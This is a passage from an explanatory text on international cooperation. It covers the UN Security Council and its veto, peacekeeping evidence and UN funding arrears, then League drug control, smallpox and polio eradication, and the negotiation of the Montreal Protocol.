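The governments that designed the United Nations wanted to avoid two weaknesses of the League, whose members had decided for themselves whether to act against an aggressor and had never included all the great powers at once. They therefore created a Security Council whose decisions bind every UN member, and gave permanent seats and a veto to five of the victorious powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China).

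### Orders without an army

The League's Covenant had left some wars legal, but Article 2 of the United Nations Charter forbids members to use or threaten force against any state's territory or independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence. In Article 25, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII. To use them, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order members to cut off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with the offender. If it considers such measures inadequate, it can take military action.

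The founders also planned to give the Council troops. In Article 43, members promised to make forces available on terms to be negotiated "as soon as possible", and Article 45 required them to keep air force units ready for urgent use. The permanent members' military chiefs worked on the plan, but by 1947 they had disagreed on the basics. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to supply equal land, sea and air forces, whereas the others wanted each to contribute according to its strengths. The talks stalled in 1948, and no state has concluded an Article 43 agreement. Although the Council can order every member to impose sanctions, it therefore depends on states to volunteer troops, which leaves it little stronger in military matters than the League's Council.

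### The price of keeping the great powers

The Council has five permanent members and ten elected for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, except on procedural matters. In practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.

Smaller states objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945, and the great powers replied that there would be no Charter without it. The veto helped to bring the United States in because it prevented the Council from committing American troops against Washington's wishes, which Lodge had feared the Covenant would allow. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. According to Ebegbulem's *The Failure Of Collective Security*, the veto was also supposed to keep the organisation from starting a larger war by taking action that a superpower opposed.

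The drawback of the veto was that the Council could not act against any of its five permanent members. Ebegbulem quotes the international lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger, who thought the Charter offered security against small and middle powers but "collective insecurity in the face of aggression by any of the world powers". In this respect the Charter is weaker than the Covenant. When the League's Assembly condemned Japan in 1933, Japan's own vote did not count. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions for its own aggression or an ally's.

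The objection is right about the veto's effect, but majority voting would not have solved the problem. A coalition can coerce a small state at little risk, but fighting a nuclear power could destroy its members. As Ebegbulem points out, a state is unlikely to take that risk when its own vital interests are not at stake. An outvoted great power might also have left the UN, as Japan left the League.

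A tally dated 7 April 2026, *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), counts 320 vetoes, which blocked 265 proposals.

| Permanent member | Vetoes on applications for UN membership | Vetoes on peace and security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 |
| Britain | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| China | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 |

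These totals are a rough guide to how often the veto has prevented action. About a third of the Soviet vetoes only kept new members out. On the other hand, governments often drop proposals that they expect a permanent member to block, and no tally includes those.

### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union, which backed the North, had been boycotting the Council since January because China's Nationalist government still held the Chinese seat after losing the civil war and retreating to Taiwan. The Council found a breach of the peace on the day of the invasion. On 27 June, it recommended that members help South Korea to repel the attack. The resolution got exactly the seven votes it needed from the Council's eleven members at the time, including Nationalist China's. In July, the Council asked the United States to command the combined force.

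President Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships into action before the Council made its recommendation, so the United States would probably have fought without it. Sixteen countries sent combat troops, but when the war ended nearly 90% of the foreign soldiers were American. The United States was in the position of the leader in the 100-state example, and the Council's approval made it easier for others to join.

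After the Soviet delegate returned in August, the Council could do nothing more. In November, the General Assembly, where each member has one vote and none has a veto, responded by adopting the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. When a veto prevents the Council from acting, the resolution allows the Assembly to meet within 24 hours and recommend, but not require, collective measures, including armed force. This procedure is in tension with Article 11 of the Charter, which requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs action to the Council. In May 1951, the Assembly recommended an embargo on arms and strategic materials against China, whose army had entered the war the previous autumn. The war ended in 1953 with an armistice line close to the original border.

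### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and soon announced that it had annexed the country. The Council demanded withdrawal on the day of the invasion and imposed a general trade embargo on 6 August. On 29 November, it authorised states working with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January and had driven Iraq out by the end of February.

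No permanent member was absent this time. The Soviet Union had long been Iraq's main arms supplier, but Mikhail Gorbachev cared more about good relations with the West than about protecting Iraq. China had no interest important enough to justify a veto. The aggression was also unusually clear, since Iraq had tried to annex Kuwait, another UN member, and the United States and the Gulf monarchies had strong reasons to reverse it. The US Defense Department put the extra cost of the war at about $61 billion, of which other governments, chiefly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, covered about $54 billion.

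The embargo was much tighter than the League's sanctions on Italy because every large supplier and customer took part. The CIA's director told Congress in December 1990 that the embargo had stopped over 90% of Iraq's imports and 97% of its exports. Iraq still had not withdrawn from Kuwait when the bombing began. Critics of the war said the embargo needed more time, but the coalition attacked before anyone could find out whether more time would have worked.

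The Council probably made more difference over Kuwait in 1990 than over Korea in 1950. Its vote made it politically easier for Arab governments to fight alongside the United States, and the US Senate approved the war by only 52 votes to 47, after President Bush had secured the Council's backing. But the Council still left each state to choose whether to fight. Korea and Kuwait remain the only two cases in which it has authorised a war to reverse one state's invasion of another, and both times the permanent members that might have objected were either absent or willing to let it happen.

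### Ukraine and the deadlock since 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day, eleven Council members voted for a resolution deploring the attack, three abstained and Russia vetoed it. The Council then used "Uniting for Peace" to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. Russia could not veto this step because it was procedural. On 2 March, the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. Like the League's vote on Manchuria, the resolution did not stop the invasion.

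The governments that imposed sanctions on Russia and armed Ukraine acted outside the UN. India and China did not join the sanctions and bought Russian oil at a discount, a temptation Ristuccia also described among states facing Italy. A Council without a veto might have ordered them to stop, but it is hard to see who would have enforced the order against China.

Disagreement in the Council has spread well beyond Ukraine. Permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation that follows the Council. Russia cast four of the eight vetoes, the United States three and China one. In 2025, the United States vetoed two drafts on the war in Gaza, and Russia vetoed two amendments to a resolution on Ukraine.

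The veto also applies to the choice of the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Council has to recommend his successor to the Assembly. At the start of December it had held ten secret straw polls without agreeing on a candidate, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general*. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth poll with eleven votes to encourage her and four to discourage her, but two of those four came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour and five against, including one from a permanent member.

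The General Assembly has got round such a deadlock before. In 1950, when the Soviet Union refused to accept a second term for Trygve Lie, the Assembly extended his term by three years on its own authority. In 1961, it appointed U Thant as acting Secretary-General.

### Peacekeeping

The Charter does not mention peacekeeping. The UN sent unarmed observers to the Middle East in 1948 and its first armed force in response to the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France, which were attacking Egypt together with Israel, vetoed action by the Council. The Assembly then met under the "Uniting for Peace" resolution and sent a lightly armed force with Egypt's consent. Peacekeeping still usually depends on the host government's consent, and a mission can find it hard to stay when the government withdraws that consent, as Mali's did in 2023. Since the end of the Cold War, most missions have gone to civil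 wars, and the Council has authorised many of them to use force to protect civilians.

Peacekeepers are best suited to an assurance game. When a civil war stops, each side may prefer peace but fear that if it disarms, the other will attack. Peacekeepers can reduce that fear by watching both armies and reporting violations. They offer much less protection against a side that wants to keep fighting.

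Measuring the effect of peacekeeping missions is difficult because the UN does not choose where to send them at random. If it prefers easy cases, peace will last longer where it has sent troops, even if they achieve nothing. If it prefers hard cases, simply comparing wars with and without peacekeepers will understate their effect.

In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is harder to keep. She then compared how long peace lasted after civil wars with and without peacekeepers. After allowing for differences such as how the fighting had ended, she estimated that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. She also interviewed former government and rebel leaders in Sierra Leone and Mozambique, which had peacekeepers, and in Bangladesh, which did not.

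Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon studied whether the size and make-up of a UN mission matter while violence continues. For *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013), they collected monthly figures on UN personnel in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicts that armed groups will kill about 106 civilians a month when no UN troops are present and fewer than two when there are 8,000. Killings were also lower when there were more police, but not when there were more unarmed observers. In *Beyond Keeping Peace* (2014), they estimated that 10,000 troops reduce battle deaths by about 70%. They adjusted for how violent each conflict had recently been, because the UN may send more troops to worse wars.

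*Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (Gilligan and Sergenti, 2008) compared each case in which the UN had intervened with similar cases in which it had not, and reached a more cautious conclusion. Missions sent after a war had ended made peace last longer, but missions sent during a war did not clearly end it sooner. This is compatible with the finding on battle deaths, since a war can become less deadly without ending.

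Studies of one outcome at a time may miss part of the benefit of peacekeeping, because a war that peacekeepers contain this year is also less likely to flare up later or spread. In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (2019), Håvard Hegre, Lisa Hultman and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård used their statistical estimates to simulate the years 2001 to 2013. In their simulation, spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds compared with no peacekeeping and prevented 150,000 deaths. That is about $1.3 million per life saved and $15 billion a year, three times the current peacekeeping budget. These results depend on the assumptions that the estimated effects are causal and that much larger spending would work as well as past spending did.

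Barbara Walter, Lise Morjé Howard and Fortna reviewed this research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2021). They found that studies using different data and methods agree unusually closely that peacekeeping limits the spread of civil war, helps settlements last and reduces killing.

The Council approves a large mission only when no permanent member objects, and those may also be the wars in which outside powers stop arming their clients and press for a settlement. Some of the effect that studies attribute to peacekeepers may therefore come from cooperation among those powers, and this bias is hard to remove. Peacekeepers still probably have some effect of their own, because the studies agree with one another and missions tend to go to difficult wars.

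Some peacekeeping missions also failed disastrously, which average results can obscure. During the genocide in Rwanda in April 1994, the Council voted to cut its force of about 2,500 to 270. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, which the Council had declared a safe area, and murdered some 8,000 men and boys. A small Dutch battalion was there but did not stop them. In both cases, governments had promised protection but would not supply the troops or take the risks it required.

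### Who pays

Under Article 17 of the Charter, the General Assembly divides the UN's expenses among its members. The United States is assessed 22% of the regular budget and 27% of the peacekeeping budget (Business Standard, *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch*, 2026). The five permanent members pay a higher rate for peacekeeping than for the regular budget. The UN uses the peacekeeping money to reimburse the countries that send troops, many of which are poor. As with Barrett's side payments, this arrangement needs some way to ensure that rich countries pay.

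The Charter's only penalty for unpaid dues is the loss of a state's vote in the General Assembly, which applies under Article 19 when the state owes at least as much as its dues for the previous two full years. A permanent member keeps its seat and veto in the Security Council. American dues come to roughly $2.2 billion a year, so the United States could owe over $4 billion before losing its Assembly vote.

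In October 2025, the United States agreed to pay only $682 million of the $1.4 billion it owed for that year's peacekeeping, and the UN prepared to cut a quarter of its peacekeeping troops and personnel worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Agrees to Pay Some But Not All* (2025). Navarro's *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that, to pay salaries that autumn, the UN borrowed $250 million from its main reserve, then $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from the accounts of closed war-crimes tribunals. The regular budget for 2026 was $3.45 billion, about 7% less than in 2025. By October 2026, the UN had cut 3,116 posts from its regular budget, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026).

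The United States paid $827 million in September 2026 but still owed over $4 billion. In October, India's delegate gave the total arrears for all members:

| Unpaid dues | A year earlier | October 2026 | Who owed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $1.87 billion | $1.46 billion | One state owed over 90% |
| Peacekeeping | $3.7 billion | $4.1 billion | Two states owed about 88% |

The UN's own rules made matters worse. For 75 years, they required it to credit unspent money to members against their future dues, even when the money was unspent only because members had not paid. States in arrears also received the credits, so non-payment lowered their next bill. In mid-2026, the Assembly's budget committee agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns only money it has received, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity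 Crisis*. The UN's controller expected to return about $320 million over the following year instead of $1.5 billion.

The Tribune's *Consistently paid its UN assessments in full, on time* (2026) reports that 141 of the UN's 193 members had paid their 2026 dues in full by 30 September, whereas a simple free-rider model would predict that most members fall behind. Most of those that paid owe small sums. India, with over a billion people, paid $35 million towards the regular budget. The UN's finances are vulnerable mainly because they depend on a few large payers. China also causes shortages by paying late, although it paid its regular dues for 2026 in full by September.

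Free riding only partly explains the American case, because the Trump administration also doubts that much of the UN's work is worth having. It used its position as the largest payer to press for cuts, and the American mission later claimed that the 2026 budget had saved the country $570 million. In January 2026, the administration announced that it would leave 66 international organisations and other bodies, more than half of them affiliated with the UN, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), but the United States kept its seat on the Security Council.

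### Is "failure" a fair word?

The UN has failed as a system for protecting all countries from all attackers. The Council has organised resistance to an invasion only twice in eighty years, and permanent members have started wars without its approval, including the American and British invasion of Iraq in 2003. But the founders accepted in 1945 that the UN would not protect countries from the five permanent members, in exchange for those members' participation. Russia's invasion of Ukraine exposed this limit.

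The UN's founders did get the participation they sought. No great power has left, and Indonesia, the only member to announce its withdrawal, returned in 1966 after less than two years. The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945, but nuclear weapons and alliances explain this at least as well as the UN does, and we cannot observe how the Cold War would have gone without it.

UN missions have probably saved many lives in civil wars where the permanent members could agree and the parties had some interest in peace, so peacekeeping should not be called a failure. It has cost about $5 billion a year in recent budgets. The cuts of 2025 and 2026 therefore fell partly on the security work with the strongest evidence of benefit.

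## Disease and drug control under the League and the United Nations

The League and the UN also took on work that did not require any state to fight another. On 18 October 1935, fifteen days after Italy invaded Ethiopia, the League published 78 pages of estimates of the dangerous drugs that each country would need in 1936, under its *Convention for limiting the manufacture and regulating the distribution of narcotic drugs*. The League was running a worldwide system of drug control while it was failing to protect Ethiopia, so any explanation of its failures has to consider the kind of task it was attempting as well as the institution itself.

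### Warnings of epidemics

The League's Health Organisation grew out of the fight against typhus in eastern Europe after the First World War. Manela recounts in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that the League helped to suppress the epidemic in Soviet Russia, although Moscow distrusted the League and had not yet joined it. The League and Moscow continued to cooperate on health throughout the 1920s. An American official also sat on the League's health committee.

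The organisation also collected news of outbreaks. From 1925, its bureau in Singapore received telegrams about cholera, plague and smallpox from ports around the Indian Ocean and the western Pacific, and broadcast a weekly summary by radio. Ports could then quarantine ships from infected places and let the rest through.

Sending a telegram cost little, and a port gained from the warnings it received even if some other ports sent none. But a government that reported an outbreak could lose trade, and the League could not check what governments told it. A League health official thought the yearly figure of 700 smallpox deaths in Europe outside Russia was "unusually low" and suspected under-reporting. Still, the work survived political quarrels. Manela quotes the bacteriologist Hans Zinsser, who wrote in 1935 that cooperation against epidemics "placidly continues, however hostile or competitive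 other relationships may become".

### Limiting the drug factories

Drug control required more of governments than disease control did, because some had profitable industries to restrain. In the 1920s, licensed factories made far more morphine, heroin and cocaine than doctors needed, and traffickers bought the surplus. A country that tightened its rules lost exports, while the traffickers found another supplier. Conventions of 1912 and 1925 regulated the trade but did not cap production. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention for Limiting the Manufacture* (1931) aimed to limit production to "the world's legitimate requirements for medical and scientific purposes". Delegates signed the final text on 13 July 1931.

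Under the convention, each government estimated how much of each drug its country would need the following year for medicine and research, for conversion into other drugs, and for stocks. A four-member Supervisory Body examined the estimates and could ask for explanations. It made its own estimates for countries that sent none, including those outside the treaty, and published all the estimates in a table. Governments could revise their estimates later. The League of Nations' *Progress Report by the Secretary* (1937) mentions three supplementary statements for 1936, covering 22 countries and 7 territories.

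The estimates determined how much the factories could make. Suppose a country's estimates allowed 100 kg of morphine for patients, 50 kg for conversion into codeine and 10 kg for stocks, and its factories had export orders for 200 kg. They could make 360 kg, less whatever the country imported. If they made more, the government had to deduct the excess from the following year's limit.

A separate body, the Permanent Central Opium Board, compared the estimates with governments' reports on production and trade, and published the results. If a country's purchases exceeded its estimate, the Board notified all the parties, which then had to refuse new exports to that country for the rest of the year, except in cases such as urgent medical need. An exporter also had to consult the Board before selling five kilograms or more to a country outside the system.

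This penalty was easier to apply than the sanctions on Italy because it affected one product and one country, and each exporter lost only a small sale. The system also depended on relatively few manufacturers. The convention could take effect only after 25 states had joined, including at least four from a list of eight that contained the main producers. It took effect on 9 July 1933, according to the United Nations' record of the *Convention for limiting the Manufacture and regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs*, which lists the United States among the parties.

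Legal heroin production fell from several tonnes a year in the late 1920s to about one tonne or less in the mid-1930s, and legal production of morphine and cocaine also fell. Much of the decline came before 1933, as European governments applied the 1925 convention and tightened their licensing, so the 1931 convention does not explain all of it.

Traffickers responded by making their own drugs. Illicit production grew in Turkey and Bulgaria, and then in China, including areas under Japanese control. The Board's statistics did not cover secret factories, so nobody knows how much of the fall in legal production they made up for. The convention also did not restrict opium growing. In 1950, UN officials were still looking for a workable way to limit raw materials, in a study now published by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The convention succeeded in controlling licensed factories, but it probably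 had much less effect on addiction.

The drug control bodies kept working through the Second World War, and the UN took over the system "as a going concern", according to a history from UNODC (1964).

### The Bruce Report

By 1939, the contrast between the League's political and technical work had led to a plan for reform. A committee under Stanley Bruce, a former Australian prime minister, presented it that August in the League of Nations' *The development of international co-operation in economic and social affairs* (1939). The report recommended that a new central committee, open to states outside the League, direct the economic and social work, which the League's Council would no longer supervise.

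The Assembly adopted the plan on 14 December 1939, the day the League expelled the Soviet Union. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told Parliament in January that ten countries would form the nucleus of the new committee (Hansard, 1940). The Spectator's *Reorganisation at Geneva* (1939) argued that the League could continue its technical work, in which it had been "notably successful", even though the war had curtailed its political role.

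The war stopped the League from carrying out the plan, but the UN's founders made a similar separation. They created an Economic and Social Council alongside the Security Council, and in 1948 governments established the World Health Organization (WHO), with its own budget and an assembly in which no state has a veto.

### Why smallpox eradication depended on the weakest country

An infectious disease dies out if each patient infects, on average, fewer than one other person. Epidemiologists use *R*₀ for the number of people a patient would infect in a population without immunity. If vaccination protects a share *p* of the population, each patient infects (1 − *p*)*R*₀ people, so the disease dies out once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*R*₀. For polio, with an *R*₀ of about 6, the threshold is roughly 83%. For measles, *R*₀ can be more than twice as high, which raises the threshold to over 90%.

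Barrett points out in *Global Disease Eradication* that every country has to reach its vaccination threshold before a disease is gone everywhere. Eradication is therefore a weakest-link good, since extra vaccination in one country cannot make up for too little in another. Botswana, for example, eliminated smallpox, but the disease then returned from South Africa.

In ordinary disease control, countries have less reason to vaccinate when their neighbours do, because they are less likely to import infections. Eradication avoids this problem when even the last country gains by eliminating the disease, as was usually true of smallpox. According to Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, India gained about as much as the United States, mainly by avoiding infections, for an extra cost of only about $17 million. India and other poor countries had already tried to eliminate smallpox but failed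 because they lacked the technical and managerial skills, so they needed help more than threats.

### Searching for cases

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959 but provided little money or staff. An intensified campaign began in January 1967, when 31 countries and territories still had endemic smallpox and 10 to 15 million people caught it each year. The main account is *Lessons and Benefits* (Fenner and colleagues, 1988), a chapter in WHO's history of the campaign. People who ran the programme, notably its director, the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson, helped write the chapter, but it describes the programme's failings in detail.

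The original plan relied on mass vaccination, with surveillance to find the remaining cases. Work in western and central Africa showed that smallpox spread more slowly than experts had thought, so teams could stop an outbreak by finding it quickly and vaccinating the people around it. This became known as ring vaccination. When someone reported a suspicious rash, health workers confirmed the diagnosis, isolated the patient, and vaccinated the household, other contacts and neighbours. They then traced the source of the infection and watched for new cases. The vaccine could protect people even a few days after exposure. Seventeen of the 21 countries in the African programme were free of smallpox within two years.

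Local staff adapted the method by showing villagers cards with pictures of the rash, offering rewards for reporting cases, and sometimes paying infected beggar families in India to stay in isolation. Freeze-dried vaccine withstood the heat, and a simple forked needle made vaccination easier. The last natural outbreak of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

WHO could not force governments to act. Some laboratory directors refused to submit their smallpox vaccine for testing, and a few countries kept using substandard batches. WHO staff had to persuade officials, sometimes by going directly to a head of state. Fenner and colleagues think national programmes alone might have eliminated smallpox in many countries but probably not worldwide.

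WHO also had to convince countries that it was safe to stop vaccinating, since some governments had concealed cases in the past. Independent scientists visited 63 countries, each at least two years after its last known case. Indonesia let its visitors go anywhere, see any records and question anyone, and most other countries followed its example. The Assembly accepted in May 1980 that smallpox was gone. Verification was easier than in arms control because a country with hidden smallpox usually wanted to get rid of it.

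### Who paid and what they gained

Fenner and colleagues estimate the costs of the campaign from 1967 to 1979 and the yearly burden of smallpox when it began:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| International spending on the campaign, total | $98 million |
| Spending by countries with endemic smallpox, total | About $200 million |
| Cost of smallpox to developing countries in 1967 | At least $1 billion |
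| Cost of smallpox to industrial countries in 1967 | About $350 million |

Industrial countries paid mainly for vaccination and quarantine. Most of the cost to developing countries was the lost economic output of people who died, an estimate extrapolated from Indian data.

Barrett compares the one-time international cost of about $100 million with savings of $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, those savings are worth $45 billion, or 450 times the cost. He leaves out national spending because he wants to measure only the extra cost of eradication over ordinary control. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Henderson as saying that, with few exceptions, endemic countries spent little more on eradication than they had already been spending on control. If all their spending is included, the ratio falls to about 150. Barrett had earlier estimated the ratio at 90. The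 exact figure matters little, since the savings of industrial countries alone were worth over 100 times the international cost.

The United States saved about $150 million a year from smallpox eradication, so it could have paid the whole international bill and still gained fifty times what it spent. Like the leader in the 100-state example, it had every reason to act alone. In practice, governments gave reluctantly. Barrett (2007) notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the initial budget passed by only two votes, and that all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years. The campaign later depended on large contributions from Sweden and others, and Barrett concludes that it "very nearly failed".

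He suggests that the United States hoped others would share the cost, and that the benefits were spread so thinly among its citizens that nobody lobbied hard for them. The failure of an earlier malaria campaign had also made donors sceptical. A government may therefore not pay for a programme even when its country would gain a lot from it.

### Why the superpowers cooperated

When WHO's director-general proposed eradicating smallpox in 1953, the United States considered it too expensive and complicated, and the Soviet Union had already left the organisation, according to the Science History Institute. The Soviet Union later returned, and in 1958 its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, made the proposal that led to the campaign. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home in 1936 but still recorded hundreds of cases a year brought in by travellers. Its leaders also wanted to display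 their success and challenge American influence in WHO.

The United States at first preferred its own project, malaria eradication. By 1965 that campaign was in trouble and the Vietnam War was damaging the country's image, so President Johnson backed smallpox eradication as a relatively cheap way to show goodwill. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* reports that the United States eventually gave $32 million and the Soviet Union 1.4 billion doses of vaccine. It puts American savings at only $15–20 million a year, far below the $150 million figure that includes lost working time and shipping delays. Even at the lower figure, the United States would have recovered its contribution in about two years.

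Cold War rivalry helped the programme because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted influence in poor countries. Neither had to give up a weapon or abandon an ally, and each could gain without the other losing. WHO gave health officials a neutral setting to settle problems quietly. When some Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, Henderson resolved the matter in private talks with his Soviet counterparts.

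### Malaria and polio

WHO's campaigns against malaria and polio show how much the smallpox programme owed to biology.

| | Smallpox | Malaria | Polio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it spreads | Between people | Through mosquitoes | Between people |
| How easily health workers can find it | Distinctive rash | Fever resembles other illnesses; some carriers feel well | Most infections cause no symptoms |
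| Main tool | One dose of a durable vaccine | Spraying houses with DDT | Repeated doses of vaccine |
| Result | Last natural case in 1977 | WHO abandoned the global goal in 1969 | Still endemic in two countries |

The malaria campaign began in 1955 with strong American support and much more money than the smallpox campaign received. But mosquitoes developed resistance to DDT, there was no vaccine, and people could catch malaria repeatedly. WHO's membership and American backing were not enough to overcome these obstacles. Management probably contributed to the failure as well. Fenner and colleagues contrast the detailed rules that malaria services had to follow everywhere with the freedom that smallpox staff had to adapt. The incentives also differed, since most rich countries had little malaria left and no malaria vaccination programme to stop paying for.

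Polio is a closer comparison because eradicating it would again let countries save on vaccination. In 2004, Barrett put the possible savings at $1.5 billion a year, including $230 million for the United States, and WHO expected to stop the wild virus by about 2005. According to CSIS, the campaign has cut cases by 99.9% since it began in 1988 and has cost over $18 billion. But polio remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had recorded 42 wild polio cases in 2026 by late October, up from 21 in all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025 (Geo News, *First polio case of 2026 confirmed in Sindh*, 2026) and only three in 2026 by late July (Ahmed, *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan*, 2026).

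Polio is harder to contain than smallpox because the virus can travel a long way before it paralyses anyone, so searching for patients reveals only a small part of an outbreak. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine also occasionally regains its strength and spreads where too few people are immune.

Incentives also weaken near the end of an eradication campaign. As *Towards the endgame and beyond* explains, parents see less reason to vaccinate when a disease is rare, and local governments may have more urgent problems. In the 1970s, famine was a far greater danger to Ethiopia than its mild form of smallpox. In Afghanistan, the Taliban have restricted house-to-house polio vaccination, and in Pakistan militants have killed vaccinators. Afghan officials blame their country's recent rise in cases on large numbers of refugees returning from Pakistan. Foreign donors can pay for vaccine and staff,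 but they still need permission and safe access from whoever controls the territory.

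## The Montreal Protocol: how the ozone treaty works

Damage to the ozone layer depends on the world's total emissions of CFCs and similar chemicals, wherever they come from. Governments could therefore begin with the few countries that used most of these chemicals, as long as consumption elsewhere did not grow too fast in the meantime. The campaign against smallpox, by contrast, depended on the last government to act, because the disease could survive in a single country.

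### From a theory to a framework treaty

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and hardly reacted with anything. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how that stability lets CFCs destroy ozone. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

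At the time, the United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs, many of them in spray cans. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978, the government banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, but it did not accept the theory as such evidence.

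Talks on a treaty began in 1981 and moved slowly. The United States and its allies wanted other countries to restrict particular uses of CFCs, starting with aerosols. The European Community preferred to limit the capacity of CFC factories, and its own factories had enough spare capacity to increase output under that limit. Each side was proposing what it had already done at home. In March 1985, governments settled for the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and set procedures for adding protocols later, but did not limit any chemical.

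Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Newspapers called the loss the ozone hole.

### Washington against Brussels

American industry began to change its position in 1986. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), DuPont announced in October of that year that it could sell alternatives to the main CFCs in volume within five years, given appropriate incentives. In practice, those incentives meant regulation, because the substitutes would cost more and few customers would buy them while CFCs remained available. American companies also feared that their own government would restrict them but not their European competitors, so they preferred a treaty to a national law.

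The American negotiators, led by the diplomat Richard Benedick, proposed cutting CFCs by 95%. The European Community, led by France, Italy and Britain, would accept only a freeze and wanted to wait for more evidence. Britain was also protecting Imperial Chemical Industries, its main CFC producer. Within the Reagan administration, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted strict controls, but the White House budget office doubted that they were worthwhile until the President's Council of Economic Advisers found that controls would cost much less and bring much greater benefits than officials had expected.

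The two sides agreed to halve CFCs by the late 1990s. Edward Parson, a historian of the negotiations quoted by Sunstein, thinks the cut was so large mainly because a group of activist American officials took an extreme position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad. His explanation gives individual choice a larger role than the models do. A calculation of national interest could explain why the United States wanted a treaty, but not why the final figure was 50%.

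### What nobody knew in September 1987

When governments signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists had not established what caused the ozone hole. Chlorine was the leading explanation, but some researchers blamed changes in air circulation or solar activity. Aircraft were still taking measurements over Antarctica that month, and the first results, which pointed to chlorine, came out two weeks after the signing. The hole had increased public alarm, but the negotiators did not base the cuts on it because its cause was still uncertain.

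Scientists also did not know whether ozone had already declined over populated regions, and their forecasts had changed repeatedly. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences projected an eventual loss of about 16%, but by 1984 it had lowered its projection to between 2% and 4%. None of the models had predicted the hole, and later expeditions showed that the models had underestimated the damage.

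The cost of replacing CFCs was uncertain as well. American companies sold more than $500 million worth of them a year, and customers owned over $128 billion worth of equipment that relied on them. Industries argued that no acceptable substitutes existed. The negotiators responded by describing the cuts as precautionary and providing for regular reviews. The figures for how much ozone each chemical destroys also came with a note that they were estimates subject to revision.

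The evidence grew stronger in March 1988, when an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### What the United States expected to gain

The EPA published its estimate of American costs and benefits in 1988. Sunstein gives the figures in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | All parties carry out the Protocol | The United States makes the same cuts alone |
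|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The EPA projected that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than five million Americans to die of skin cancer by 2165 and more than 25 million to develop cataracts. Halving CFC use would reduce these figures to 200,000 deaths and two million cataract cases.

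Such estimates depend heavily on how one values lives and discounts distant benefits. The EPA used a low discount rate and had an interest in showing that the treaty was worthwhile. But even if it had overstated the benefits sixtyfold, the benefits of acting alone would still have exceeded the costs. A more serious concern is that CFC production might have moved abroad if only the United States had made cuts, which would have reduced the benefits of acting alone.

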